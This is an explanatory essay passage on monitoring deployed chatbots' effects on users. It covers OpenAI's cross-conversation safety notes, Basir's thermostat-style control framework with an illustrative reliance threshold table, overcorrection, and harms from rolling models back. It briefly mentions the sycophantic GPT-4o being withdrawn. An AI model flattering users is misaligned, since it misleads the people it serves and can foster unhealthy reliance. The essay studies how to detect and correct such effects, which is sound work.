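Some effects will appear only after release, and companies can then change how a chatbot responds without retraining it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding new instructions or stricter safeguards to a conversation once a measurement crosses a threshold. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. It has also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In another post, OpenAI said it was working to improve its safeguards in long conversations.

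OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) extends this to separate conversations. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. This partly addresses the example by Mitchell and colleagues in which a user mentions depressive thoughts in ten weekly conversations. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the notes increased safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The announcement doesn't include starting rates, so a 39% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 60% to 83%.

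The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. A mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect later conversations. The system also covers only self-harm and harm to others, so someone who gradually stops seeing friends may never trigger a note.

Basir's proposal would cover slower changes too. He treats an AI system and the people around it as something to keep within safe limits, much as a thermostat keeps a room within a range of temperatures. Measurements serve as sensors, changes to the product as controls, and a governing body supervises the whole. His examples include medical triage, where the rate of missed cases must not differ too much between groups of patients. For a chatbot, the limits might apply to the increase in reliance compared with a control group:

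| Increase in reliance (standard deviations) | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.05 | Continue monitoring |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Survey more users and interview some of them |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Stop offering the version to new users and correct the behaviour |
| Above 0.20 | Return everyone to an earlier version in stages |

These thresholds are invented. Basir also proposes that a system too uncertain about a decision should hand it to a person or fall back on a safe option. By the same logic, a company with too little data on its users should have someone review the case instead of assuming all is well.

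A company can overcorrect if it keeps changing a chatbot before the effects on users appear. Suppose a reduction in the chatbot's warmth takes 12 weeks to affect users' reliance on it, and the company reduces warmth slightly every week until measured reliance falls. By then it will have made 12 reductions when one might have been enough. Waiting 12 weeks between reductions avoids this, but it leaves users exposed to an overly warm chatbot for longer if the first reduction is too small. Measuring the chatbot's warmth as well would at least show immediately how much each reduction had changed its behaviour.

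Withdrawing or changing a model to fix a problem can itself harm users. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, before many people could have grown used to it. If people had used it for six months, a sudden return to an earlier version could have distressed those who had become attached, as the overnight change to Replika did. The company would then have needed to warn users and make the change gradually, unless the danger was acute.

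Someone also needs the authority to act when a model exceeds a limit. In Basir's design, governing bodies make the final decision on major interventions. If the company can raise a limit whenever a popular model exceeds it, the limit does little to constrain the company. An outside body could hold the company to limits set before the results were known, but it would need access to the measurements.
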